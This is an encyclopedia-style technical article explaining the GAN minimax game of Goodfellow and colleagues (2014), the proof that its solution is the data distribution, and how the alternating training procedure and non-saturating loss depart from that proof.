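# Generative adversarial networks: the minimax game and the alternating training procedure

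## Generative models before 2014 and the ideas the game uses

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method for producing artificial data, most often images, that resemble a given collection of real data. It uses two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real rather than generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to make these estimates more accurate and the generator to make them less accurate. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues at the Université de Montréal introduced the method in June 2014 in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. They proved that an idealised form of this contest has a single solution, at which the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data exactly. They trained their networks with small alternating adjustments, a procedure that took less computation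 but that the proof does not cover. Much of the later research on GANs concerns the gap between the proof and this procedure.

### Learning a distribution from examples

A generative model is trained on a set of examples, such as a hundred thousand photographs of faces, and treats each one as a random draw from an unknown probability distribution, p_data. The model learns a second distribution, p_model, which should match p_data. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so its distribution is defined over a space of 784 dimensions, where nearly every point is an image that looks like static. Some models provide a density, a formula for how probable each possible image is, while others only produce samples. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, places GANs mainly in the second group.

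A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. To train one, a researcher chooses a loss, a number that is high when the network performs badly, and computes its gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. The standard algorithm for computing the gradient is backpropagation. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. Each step normally uses a minibatch, a small random selection of training examples, which gives a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole training set but takes much less computation.

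The usual loss for a generative model comes from maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a set of parameters is the probability that the model assigns to the observed data, which is the product of p_model(x) over all training examples x. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that maximise this product. If a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 flips, the likelihood of a heads probability θ is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which peaks at θ = 0.7. In practice one maximises the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and peaks in the same place. Since probabilities must add up to 1, a model that raises its density at the training examples must lower it elsewhere.

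Maximum likelihood has an equivalent description through the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a distribution Q lies from a distribution P:

KL(P‖Q) = the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over x drawn from P.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Its value depends on their order. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads with probability ¼, KL(P‖Q) is 0.144 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.131. Maximising the average log-likelihood amounts to minimising KL(p_data‖p_model), with the training set standing in for p_data, because the divergence equals the negative average log-likelihood plus a constant that does not depend on the model. The divergence is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something that occurs in the data, so maximum likelihood heavily penalises omissions.

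The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that is always finite. It averages the KL divergences of P and Q from their even mixture M = (P + Q)/2: JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M). It is 0 when P and Q are equal. If they do not overlap, M equals P/2 where P has probability mass and Q/2 where Q does, so both KL terms equal log 2, and so does the JSD.

Neither divergence is easy to measure between two collections of images, and since 2017 researchers have mostly scored image generators by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They pass real and generated images through Inception-v3, an image-classification network, and record its internal features. They then fit a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each set of features, using its mean and covariance, and compute the distance between the two Gaussians. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 means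 that the two sets of features have the same mean and covariance, though the collections may still differ in other ways.

### The normalising constant and the Markov chain

Maximum likelihood needs a density that integrates to 1, which was difficult for deep models to provide. A network can easily give every image x a positive score s(x) that is higher for likelier images. Turning these scores into probabilities requires dividing them by Z, their sum over all possible images, which is called the normalising constant or partition function. Even if every pixel is either black or white, the sum for a 28 by 28 image has 2⁷⁸⁴ terms, about 10²³⁶, and Z changes whenever the parameters change.

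The gradient also depends on Z. The gradient of log p_model(x) is the gradient of log s(x) minus the gradient of log Z, and the gradient of log Z equals the average gradient of log s over samples from the model. A training step therefore raises the score of real examples and lowers the score of the model's own samples, which must first be drawn. For Boltzmann machines, a family of networks prominent in the deep-learning revival after 2006, researchers drew them with a Markov chain, which starts from some image and repeatedly changes it at random according to a fixed rule. Under suitable conditions, the chain eventually yields fair samples from the model. As Goodfellow explains, this can take very long, no clear test shows whether it has happened, and in practice people often used the samples too early. Chains also get stuck, because getting from a convincing handwritten 3 to a convincing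 8 by small changes, for example, usually means passing through images that the model rates as very improbable.

Goodfellow told Bauman (2025), in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, that researchers had struggled for a long time to generate recognisable handwritten digits with Boltzmann machines, whereas his first GAN produced them in two minutes. In a public review of *Generative Adversarial Nets*, a reviewer for NIPS (the machine-learning conference now named NeurIPS) objected that even if maximum likelihood could have been computed exactly, generative models might not have been useful for tasks such as labelling images. The authors replied that deep Boltzmann machines fitted even their training data poorly, and that running the Markov chain for more steps always reduced the error. Their reply suggests that sampling was one cause of the poor fit, though it leaves open how useful better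 models would have been.

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) interprets much of the design of deep generative models as a response to the normalisation problem, and each response has a drawback. Autoregressive models multiply together the probability of each value given the values before it. Every factor is easy to normalise, but the model must generate values one at a time. In 2016, DeepMind's speech model WaveNet needed two minutes of computation to produce one second of audio. Models built from invertible transformations have an exact density, but their random input must have as many dimensions as their output. Variational autoencoders maximise a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and where the bound is loose they can learn the wrong distribution. A GAN generator makes a whole sample in one pass, with no Markov chain and few restrictions on its design. The drawback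 Goodfellow names is that training a GAN requires finding the equilibrium of a game, which is harder than minimising a function.

### Zero-sum games and their equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number V describes the outcome. The maximiser wants V high and the minimiser wants it low. In matching pennies, the standard small example, each player lays down a coin, heads or tails. If the coins match, the minimiser pays the maximiser 1, so V = 1. If they differ, the maximiser pays the minimiser 1, so V = −1.

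If the minimiser must lay down a coin first, in full view, the maximiser matches it and V = 1, whichever side is up. This is the minimax value, the minimum over the minimiser's choices of the maximum over the maximiser's replies. If the maximiser must go first, the minimiser lays down the opposite side and V = −1, the maximin value. A player never does worse by seeing the other's choice first, so in any zero-sum game maximin is at most minimax.

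A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, where each player must choose either heads or tails, because in every combination one player would gain by turning their coin over. If the players took turns making their best reply, they would cycle through the four combinations forever.

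The difficulty disappears if the players can use mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each move. If the maximiser shows heads with probability a and the minimiser with probability b, the expected value of V is (2a − 1)(2b − 1). Either player can make this 0 by choosing ½, whatever the other does. Minimax and maximin are therefore both 0, and a = b = ½ is a Nash equilibrium.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two orders always give the same value in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies, if the players may choose among them at random. The expected payoff in such a game is linear in each player's probabilities. Later theorems extend the result to continuous choices. It holds if each player's set of strategies is convex and compact, and V is continuous, convex (roughly bowl-shaped) in the minimiser's choice and concave (roughly dome-shaped) in the maximiser's.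 A set of strategies is convex if any blend of two available strategies is also available, and in ordinary finite-dimensional space it is compact if it is closed and bounded.

If V doesn't have the shape the minimax theorem requires, the value of the game can depend on who moves first. Suppose the maximiser chooses x and the minimiser chooses y, both between 0 and 1, with V = (x − y)². If the minimiser moves second, it can copy x and hold V to 0. If it moves first, its best choice is y = ½, and the maximiser replies with 0 or 1, which gives V = ¼. The order matters here because V is convex in x, while the theorem requires it to be concave in x.

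In a GAN, the strategies are the weights of two neural networks. Each network has one setting of its weights at a time, which is a pure strategy, and V is generally neither convex in the generator's weights nor concave in the discriminator's. Von Neumann's theorem therefore does not guarantee that min-max and max-min give the same value or that an equilibrium exists. Goodfellow uses a weaker, local notion of Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can reduce its loss by making a small change to its own weights.

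### Noise-contrastive estimation

Training a generative model by way of a classifier is an older idea than the GAN. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, used it at the University of Helsinki to get round the normalising constant. Their method mixes the real data with artificial noise from a distribution whose formula the researcher knows, such as a Gaussian, and fits a classifier that separates the two. The classifier is not a separate network. With equal amounts of data and noise, it computes the probability that x is real from the model's own density:

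h(x) = p_model(x) / (p_model(x) + p_noise(x)).

Training maximises the average of log h(x) over the data plus the average of log(1 − h(x)) over the noise, the same kind of score that a GAN's discriminator maximises. The best possible classifier depends on the correct ratio of data density to noise density at every point. The noise density is known, so multiplying it by this ratio gives the data density.

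The normalising constant then requires no integral. The fuller account, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012), defines the model as log p_model(x) = log s(x) + c and fits c along with the other parameters. Maximum likelihood cannot fit c this way, because raising c without limit raises the likelihood without limit. In noise-contrastive estimation, a larger c also makes the classifier assign noise samples a higher probability of being real, which lowers the score on those samples. Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the score has one maximum and no other extremum, provided that the noise reaches every region where data occur. The maximum lies at the true density, so the fitted model integrates to 1 without a constraint that forces it to.

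How much the model learns depends on the noise. If the noise looks nothing like the data, even a crude model can separate the two. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that learning slows dramatically once the model has a roughly correct distribution over even a few of the variables. Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommended using a large sample of noise that resembles the data, and suggested fitting a preliminary model to generate it.

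Goodfellow (2014), in *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, took that suggestion to its extreme by copying the model after every training step and using the copy as the noise. The model and the noise are then equal at the start of each step, so h(x) = ½ everywhere. The noise term contributes nothing to the expected gradient, because a normalised model's total probability stays at 1 however its parameters change. The data term contributes half the maximum-likelihood gradient. This links the two methods, but it loses much of the advantage of noise-contrastive estimation, because the noise samples now have to come from the model.

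In a GAN, unlike in noise-contrastive estimation, the source of the fake samples improves during training, and the classifier is a separate network with no model density inside it. In the NIPS version of their paper, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues wrote that the main limitation of noise-contrastive estimation is the need to evaluate and differentiate through the densities of both the noise and the model, neither of which a GAN requires.

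### Schmidhuber's networks and the question of priority

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber set neural networks against each other in the early 1990s, and Schmidhuber (2019) describes two such methods. In predictability minimisation, an encoder network turns data into a code of several numbers, and a predictor network learns to guess each number from the rest. The predictor is trained to minimise its error, while the encoder is trained to maximise it. If training fully succeeds, no part of the code carries information about any other part. In artificial curiosity, which he dates to 1990, one network generates outputs, such as actions, and another learns to predict their effects. The second network minimises its prediction error while the first maximises it, which steers the first towards outputs whose effects the second cannot yet predict.

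Schmidhuber claims that GANs are a special case of artificial curiosity in which the effect of an output is 1 if the output belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise.

The June 2014 version of the GAN paper did not discuss predictability minimisation (PM). A NIPS reviewer pointed out that PM turns data into independent numbers, while a GAN turns independent random numbers into data, and asked whether the new method should be called "inverse PM". Goodfellow and colleagues responded in the conference version, where they described PM as the most relevant earlier work on competing networks and gave three differences. They wrote that competition is the only training criterion in a GAN, whereas in PM it supplements another task. PM compares single numbers, whereas a GAN's generator passes a whole high-dimensional output to the discriminator. They also described PM as minimising an objective function,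 not as a minimax game.

Schmidhuber rejects the last of these, and he is right if the method works as he describes it, because an encoder that maximises what a predictor minimises is playing a minimax game. The reply does not address artificial curiosity, although his claim that GANs are a special case rests on it. How well that claim holds depends on how broadly one defines artificial curiosity. A GAN's discriminator trains on real examples that no generator produced, while the predictor in artificial curiosity, as Schmidhuber summarises it, learns the effects of the other network's outputs.

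"Generative Adversarial Nets" warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator. The reviewer who proposed the name remarked in the NIPS review that adversarial predictability minimisation had similar drawbacks.

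## The 2014 game and the proof that its solution is the data distribution

A GAN's generator G turns random numbers z into a sample G(z). The numbers come from a simple fixed distribution, usually Gaussian or uniform, and Goodfellow and colleagues write p_g for the resulting distribution of samples. For example, if z is uniform between 0 and 1 and G(z) = z², half of the samples fall below ¼, because z is below ½ half the time. Samples are denser where G changes slowly with z and sparser where it changes quickly, so adjusting G changes p_g. D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real.

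### The value function

A single number, the value function, scores every pair of D and G:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

E stands for an average over real examples x in the first term and over noise z in the second, and the logarithms are natural. The first term is the average log-probability that D assigns to the label "real" when the input is real. An example with D(x) = 0.9 contributes −0.105 and one with D(x) = 0.1 contributes −2.303. A confident mistake lowers the score far more than a hesitant answer does. The second term is the same kind of average for generated samples and the label "generated". A discriminator that returns ½ for every input scores log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, about −1.386. One that always assigns probability 1 to the correct label scores 0, the highest possible value.

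The discriminator maximises V and the generator minimises it, so the game is to find the minimum over G of the maximum over D of V. Goodfellow points out in his 2016 tutorial that when the discriminator raises V, it lowers the standard loss for a two-class classifier trained with the label 1 on real examples and 0 on generated ones. G appears only in the second term of V, which the generator lowers by producing samples that D rates as probably real.

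Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police who try to detect their money. Competition improves both teams until nobody can tell the counterfeits from genuine notes. The comparison leaves out how the generator learns, which is by backpropagation through the discriminator. Each generated sample comes with the direction of change that would raise the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the sample is real. Real examples affect the generator only through the discriminator. They thought this might be a statistical advantage, because training does not copy pieces of the examples directly into the generator's weights.

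### The best discriminator for a fixed generator

To analyse the game, Goodfellow and colleagues set the networks aside. They let p_g be any probability density and D any function with values between 0 and 1, which amounts to giving both players unlimited capacity. Averaging over noise z is the same as averaging over samples x from p_g, so V becomes one integral over all possible x:

V = ∫ [p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx.

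The value of D at one point affects the integrand only at that point, so one can choose the best D(x) separately for each x. Write a for p_data(x), b for p_g(x) and y for D(x). The task is then to maximise a log y + b log(1 − y). Its derivative, a/y − b/(1 − y), is zero when a(1 − y) = by, which gives y = a/(a + b). The function is concave in y, so this point is its maximum. Proposition 1 of the 2014 paper follows:

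D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

If the data density at x is three times the generator's, D*(x) is ¾. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the optimal discriminator as reflecting the local balance between the two densities. Rearranging the formula gives D*/(1 − D*) = p_data/p_g, so a well-trained discriminator provides an estimate of the density ratio even though neither density has a known formula. The classifier in noise-contrastive estimation has the same form, but a GAN's discriminator must learn the ratio from samples alone. Goodfellow regards estimating the ratio this way as the approximation GANs use in place of the Markov chains of Boltzmann machines and the lower bound of variational autoencoders.

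Where both densities are zero, the integrand is zero whatever D is, and the formula for D* is undefined. Goodfellow's derivation in the tutorial therefore assumes that both densities are positive everywhere. Biau, Sangnier and colleagues (2018) proved in *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* that D* is the only maximiser if p_g is positive almost everywhere, that is, except on a set of zero volume. They wrote that nobody had previously known whether the maximiser was unique, but the pointwise argument nearly shows that it is, because the curve a log y + b log(1 − y) has a single peak.

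### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

Once D has its best value for every generator, only the generator's choice remains. Let C(G) be the maximum of V over D. Substituting D* gives

C(G) = E over p_data of log[p_data/(p_data + p_g)] + E over p_g of log[p_g/(p_data + p_g)].

The denominator is 2M, where M is again the even mixture, (p_data + p_g)/2. Taking the 2 out of each logarithm subtracts log 2 twice, and what remains are the two KL divergences that define the JSD:

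C(G) = −log 4 + KL(p_data‖M) + KL(p_g‖M) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_g).

When the discriminator is optimal, minimising V is the same as minimising the JSD between the data distribution and the generator's. The JSD lies between 0 and log 2, so C lies between −log 4 and 0. C is 0 whenever the two distributions do not overlap, however far apart they are. This difficulty became central to GAN research in 2017.

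C reaches its minimum, −log 4, if and only if p_g = p_data (Theorem 1 of the 2014 paper). Neither KL term can be negative, so the JSD is zero only if p_data and p_g both equal M, and therefore each other. At that point D* is ½ everywhere, meaning the discriminator can do no better than guess.

The solution is also a Nash equilibrium of the idealised game. If p_g = p_data, no discriminator can raise V above −log 4. If D = ½ everywhere, V is −log 4 whatever the generator produces, so the generator cannot gain by changing. Because the game is zero-sum, this equilibrium makes the minimax and maximin values equal, so the order of play does not affect the value. But *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) notes that every generator distribution is optimal against this discriminator. Moving away from p_data therefore raises V only if D then adapts.

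The theorem identifies a unique distribution, but different generators can produce it. For example, if z is uniform between 0 and 1, the functions z² and (1 − z)² produce the same distribution of samples. The original derivation used probability densities, but the result does not depend on them. Wang (2020), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Generative Adversarial Nets (GAN)*, points out that p_g can have a density only if z has at least as many dimensions as the data. The distribution of real images may also lack a density. Wang suggests that images of handwritten digits, though points in 784 dimensions, may lie on a surface of only about 20. He proved that p_g = p_data with D = ½ on the data still solves the game for arbitrary probability distributions.

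### A game with two outcomes

Suppose the data are flips of a fair coin, so p_data = (0.5, 0.5), and the generator produces heads 90% of the time, so p_g = (0.9, 0.1). The best discriminator assigns heads a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.357 of being real. For tails the probability is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.833, which is higher because the generator seldom produces tails.

The real flips contribute ½ log 0.357 + ½ log 0.833 ≈ −0.606 to V. The generated flips contribute 0.9 log 0.643 + 0.1 log 0.167 ≈ −0.577. C is therefore about −1.183, which is 0.203 above the minimum of −1.386. The JSD is half of that gap, about 0.102 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Calculating the JSD directly gives the same value. The mixture M is (0.7, 0.3), and the two KL divergences from it are 0.087 and 0.116, which average to 0.102.

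The same calculation for other generators gives the following values.

| Generator's probability of heads | Best D for heads | Best D for tails | C | JSD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.357 | 0.833 | −1.183 | 0.102 |
| 0.8 | 0.385 | 0.714 | −1.285 | 0.051 |
| 0.7 | 0.417 | 0.625 | −1.344 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1.386 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.333 | −0.955 | 0.216 |

### Proposition 2: convergence to the data distribution

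Theorem 1 identifies the solution but does not show that training will reach it. According to Goodfellow and colleagues' Proposition 2, p_g converges to p_data if both players have enough capacity, D reaches its optimum for the current generator at every step, and each step then changes p_g so as to improve C.

In the coin example, if D is fixed and the generator produces heads with probability q, then V is a constant plus q log(1 − D(heads)) + (1 − q) log(1 − D(tails)), which is a straight line in q. Each discriminator gives such a line. C is the maximum over discriminators, so its graph is the upper edge of all these lines. That edge can only bend upwards, so C is convex.

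At q = 0.9, the highest line is the one for the discriminator (0.357, 0.833), and its slope is log 0.643 − log 0.167 ≈ 1.350. This line touches the graph of C at q = 0.9 and never rises above it elsewhere, so C has the same slope there. The generator can therefore find the downhill direction, which here is towards fewer heads, by treating D as fixed, without calculating how the best D would respond. Because C is convex, the process can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global, and Theorem 1 shows that the global minimum is unique, so sufficiently small steps should lead to q = ½. With images instead of coin flips, V is still linear in p_g for each fixed D, and the rest of the argument carries over.

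Each line approximates C well only near the point where they touch. Suppose the generator starts at q = 0.9 and lowers V as far as it can with D held fixed. It moves to q = 0, where the old discriminator gives V ≈ −2.398. Once D adjusts, V rises to C = −0.955, which is worse than at the start, and the JSD has more than doubled. Goodfellow explained the general problem in December 2014, writing that a generator step lowers V for the current discriminator, and that this V is only a lower bound on C.

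Steps can also be too small. If q goes from 0.9 to 0.8, then to 0.75, then to 0.725, with each step half the size of the last, C improves at every step but q converges to 0.7. The conditions of Proposition 2, read literally, therefore do not guarantee its conclusion. Convex optimisation has standard remedies, such as using steps that shrink towards zero but whose sum grows without limit. Goodfellow and colleagues, however, specified only that the updates be "sufficiently small". Wang calls the proposition "not rigorous" from a purely mathematical standpoint and treats it as a heuristic justification for the training algorithm.

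In *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge*, Huang and Zhang (2022) wrote that the 2014 theory had not shown whether or how an initial density can evolve gradually into the data density. They analysed an idealised continuous-time process in which each generated point x moves with velocity ∇D(x)/(2(1 − D(x))), where ∇D(x) points in the direction in which D rises fastest at x and D is always optimal for the current density. Points therefore drift towards places where the data are denser relative to the generated samples. Huang and Zhang proved that the JSD never increases during this process and that the generated density converges to the data density.

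Their theorem requires the data density to be positive everywhere and fairly smooth, and the initial density to be no greater than some fixed multiple of it. Data confined to a thin surface would violate the requirement of positive density everywhere, and Wang suspects that handwritten digits are confined in this way. Even so, the theorem strengthens the case for the central idea of Proposition 2, that with an optimal discriminator and direct control of the density, moving downhill on the JSD can recover the data distribution.

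### What the proof assumes

Proposition 2 relies on four idealisations:

- Both players have unlimited capacity, so that p_g can be any distribution and D any function.
- The discriminator reaches its exact optimum before every change to the generator.
- Each update changes the density p_g itself, not the weights of a network that produces it.
- The averages in V are exact, taken over the whole of p_data and p_g.

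The training algorithm in the same paper satisfies none of these conditions. It changes the weights of two finite networks, takes a few gradient steps on D although the proof requires an optimal D, and estimates the averages from minibatches.

Even with unlimited computation, we could not compute the exact averages, because we have only a finite set of examples from p_data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore presents the JSD identity as a result about the population version of the objective, which training replaces with minibatch averages. If the training examples stand in for p_data, the exact solution of the game is a generator that reproduces only the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of a related danger, that fully optimising D on a finite dataset would lead to overfitting, in which a network fits its particular examples at the expense of the underlying distribution.

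A generator with limited capacity may be unable to make p_g equal p_data. Biau and colleagues consider this the normal case, because real data are too complex for any given family of generators to contain their distribution. The natural target is then the generator with the smallest JSD from the data. They proved that exactly one setting of the parameters achieves this, provided, among other things, that different parameters always give different distributions and that the generator can also produce any mixture of two distributions it can produce. Neural networks generally meet neither requirement. They fail the first because exchanging two internal units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the output.

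The proof relies on convexity, which is no longer guaranteed when training adjusts a network's weights instead of the density itself. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that building G from a neural network "introduces multiple critical points in parameter space". A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, and it need not be the best setting. They still considered neural networks reasonable to use, despite the "lack of theoretical guarantees", because they perform well in practice. In 2014 most of the evidence for that performance came from networks trained to minimise a single loss, so it was weaker evidence about two networks trained against each other.

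Even a very small GAN can lose the convexity that the theory needs. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* considers one-dimensional data and noise with a linear generator, G(z) = cz + d. If the discriminator computes u = ex + f, where e and f are its weights, and converts u into a probability with the usual S-shaped function 1/(1 + exp(−u)), then log(1 − D) for a generated sample is a concave function of u. Since u is linear in c and d, V is concave in the generator's weights, whereas the theory needs it to be convex because the generator minimises it. V is still linear in p_g, so the convexity is lost only because the generator adjusts c and d instead of adjusting p_g directly.

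*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020) draws the same distinction for the two players together. The payoff is concave in the discriminator and convex in the generated distribution, but it cannot be expected to keep these properties as a function of the weights. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still separates the ideal game from its neural version for this reason. The set of available strategies also need not be convex, because the average of two discriminators that a given network can represent may be a function that it cannot represent.

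Maximum likelihood training of neural networks is also non-convex, but the consequences are milder. Goodfellow observed in December 2014 that maximising a smooth, bounded likelihood may end at a poor solution but will still reach a critical point. He wrote that for GANs without convexity, the existing theory "does not specify what will happen". A generator step might lower V for the current discriminator without improving C, and the two networks might then oscillate instead of converging. He thought this could explain why GANs had so far underfitted their training data, but said he had no positive evidence for this.

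## The alternating procedure of 2014 and where it departs from the proof

Proposition 2 requires the discriminator to reach its optimum before every change to the generator, which means training one network to completion inside the training loop of another. Goodfellow's fellow students thought this impractical before the first GAN existed. He told Bauman that they wanted to train an image generator by checking statistics of its output, such as the average brightness and the products of pairs and triplets of pixels. An image has far too many triplets to process, so he suggested that a second network could learn which features to check. They objected that one network was hard enough to train without putting another in the inner loop. The 2014 procedure avoids this difficulty by training the discriminator for only a few steps at a time.

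### Algorithm 1

Goodfellow and colleagues set out the procedure as Algorithm 1. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw m noise vectors z and m real examples x. Move the discriminator's weights a small step in the direction that raises the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))) over this minibatch. Do this k times, with new draws each time.
2. Draw m new noise vectors. Move the generator's weights one small step in the direction that lowers the average of log(1 − D(G(z))).

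The average in step 1 estimates V. Step 2 uses only the second term of V and keeps the discriminator's weights fixed. Because step 2 draws new noise, the generator learns from samples that the discriminator was not just trained on. The next iteration starts from both networks' updated weights.

The number k is a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, which they called "the least expensive option", so the networks took one step each in turn. They also used momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. Co-author Sherjil Ozair posted a draft configuration for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on GitHub as sherjilozair, though the published settings may differ. It used 50,000 training images in minibatches of 100, so one pass over the data took 500 steps. The momentum fraction rose from 0.5 to 0.7. If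 the gradient stayed constant, a fraction of 0.5 would eventually make each step twice as long as it would be without momentum, and 0.7 would make it 3.3 times as long.

Alternating the updates soon became optional. In his 2016 tutorial, Goodfellow described GAN training as simultaneous updates, in which both networks compute their gradients from the same current weights, and wrote that one such step for each network worked best in practice.

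### Stopping short of the optimal discriminator

Goodfellow and colleagues gave two reasons for not training D to completion, overfitting and the amount of computation required. According to Goodfellow's tutorial, fully maximising V takes tens of thousands of steps. At 10,000 discriminator steps for each generator step, a run with 100,000 generator steps would need a billion discriminator steps, compared with 100,000 for Algorithm 1 with k = 1.

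The coin from the previous section shows how overfitting arises. Suppose the generator already produces fair flips, so that the true JSD is 0, but D sees only two real flips and two generated ones. One time in eight, the real flips are both heads and the generated ones both tails, or the reverse, and the best discriminator for that sample separates them perfectly. Averaged over all possible samples, a fully trained discriminator would detect a JSD of 0.19 nats. A generator that followed that discriminator's gradient would often move away from the correct answer. A larger sample soon fixes this for a coin, but two photographs are almost never identical, so a flexible enough discriminator can memorise the training images and reject everything else.

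Goodfellow and colleagues alternated updates to the discriminator D and the generator G to keep D near its optimum "so long as G changes slowly enough". They compared this to the training of Boltzmann machines, where a Markov chain supplies samples from the model. After each change to the model, the chain can continue from its last state instead of restarting. If the model has changed only a little, a few more steps bring the samples nearly up to date. A GAN keeps the discriminator's weights from one iteration to the next for the same reason. However, a Markov chain reaches the right distribution under suitable conditions if the model stops changing, whereas gradient ascent on the discriminator's weights may stop at a poor solution even if the generator is held fixed.

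Whether G changes slowly enough depends on the step sizes, and Algorithm 1 does not make the generator's steps smaller than the discriminator's. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) contains a proposition that alternating gradient descent cannot keep D optimal on the training sample if both networks have the same learning rate and k is fixed. The proof's central condition therefore fails for the simplest version of the procedure, although losing optimality on the sample is not a serious problem in itself, since a discriminator that is optimal there may have overfitted.

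Goodfellow reported that k > 1 did not usually bring a clear improvement. He still found using a larger k sensible, because it should bring D closer to its optimum, and only an optimal discriminator estimates the density ratio correctly.

### The non-saturating loss

A second heuristic changes what the generator minimises. Early in training, generated samples look nothing like the data, and D rejects them with high confidence. The generator's loss, log(1 − D(G(z))), is then close to its upper limit of 0 and nearly flat, or saturated, so the generator learns almost nothing from its least realistic samples. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested minimising −log D(G(z)) instead.

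To compare the two losses, let u be the discriminator's logit, which its last layer converts into a probability D = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The derivative with respect to u is −D for log(1 − D) and −(1 − D) for −log D. Both derivatives are negative, so minimizing either loss raises u for every sample and moves the discriminator's output towards "real", but the derivatives differ in magnitude.

| D(G(z)) | Size of slope, saturating loss | Size of slope, non-saturating loss |
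|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When D assigns a sample a 99% probability of being fake, the slope of the non-saturating loss is 99 times that of the minimax loss. The rest of the backpropagation is the same for both losses, so the sample's contribution to the generator's gradient is also 99 times as large. That contribution still depends on how u varies with the image, and neither loss produces a useful gradient where u is flat.

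Goodfellow explained the difference by comparing both losses with an ordinary classifier's, which has a steep slope when the answer is wrong and flattens out only once it is right. In the minimax game, the generator tries to maximise the discriminator's loss, which is flat when the discriminator is right, so the generator gets little gradient when it is doing badly. The non-saturating loss gives the generator a classifier's loss, computed as if the correct label for its samples were "real". He wrote that the only reason for this change was to give each player a strong gradient when it is losing.

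Algorithm 1 uses the saturating loss, but most of the 2014 experiments used the non-saturating one. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues pointed out in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) that the original code offers both losses and that the published configurations select the non-saturating loss.

Fedus and colleagues also tested how this loss behaves with a better-trained discriminator. They placed artificial data along a line in a high-dimensional space and trained simple generators for 200,000 steps with different values of k. Five discriminator steps per generator step did not make the gradient vanish. With 100, the networks performed worse than with 1, 5 or 10. In this experiment, training the discriminator closer to its optimum, which the proof would favour, did not improve the generator.

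### Whether the two losses have the same solution

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the non-saturating loss "results in the same fixed point of the dynamics", meaning a state in which gradient updates change neither network. They gave no proof, but the claim is easy to check at the ideal solution, where p_g = p_data and D = ½ everywhere. The discriminator is already optimal there. Since D is constant, moving a generated sample in any direction leaves D unchanged, so the generator's gradient is zero under either loss.

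The two games are also similar near this point. Both slopes in the table are 0.5 at D = ½. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) shows that the generator and discriminator affect each other's gradients in the equal and opposite way found in a zero-sum game. Results about small disturbances of the ideal equilibrium can therefore often apply to both losses.

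The claim fails if the generator cannot match the data. Suppose the data take three values, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The generator can vary its probability q of producing A, but the remainder is always split equally between B and C. If it takes small steps against a discriminator that is always optimal, q settles at about 0.55 with the saturating loss, which is the value that minimises the JSD, and at about 0.68 with the non-saturating loss. The difference comes from C. The generator produces C too often, so the discriminator rates it as probably fake. The non-saturating loss penalises such outputs more heavily, so the generator produces less of C, even though it must also produce less of B, which was already too rare.

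Real generators usually cannot match the data either. In that case, generator steps under the non-saturating loss no longer minimize the JSD, even with an optimal discriminator. In 2017, researchers began to study what these steps minimize instead.

The change of loss also makes the game no longer zero-sum, because the generator's loss is not the negative of the discriminator's. No single function V defines both players' objectives. The minimax and maximin values of V still exist, but they describe a different game from the one used to train most of the 2014 networks.

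### Assumptions and replacements

Apart from the limited capacity of both networks, the procedure departs from the proof in four ways.

| The proof assumes | The 2014 procedure | What no longer follows |
|---|---|---|
| D reaches its optimum for the current generator | D takes k steps, with k = 1 in the experiments | Each generator step lowers C |
| Each generator step changes the density p_g | Each generator step changes the weights of G | The generator faces a convex problem |
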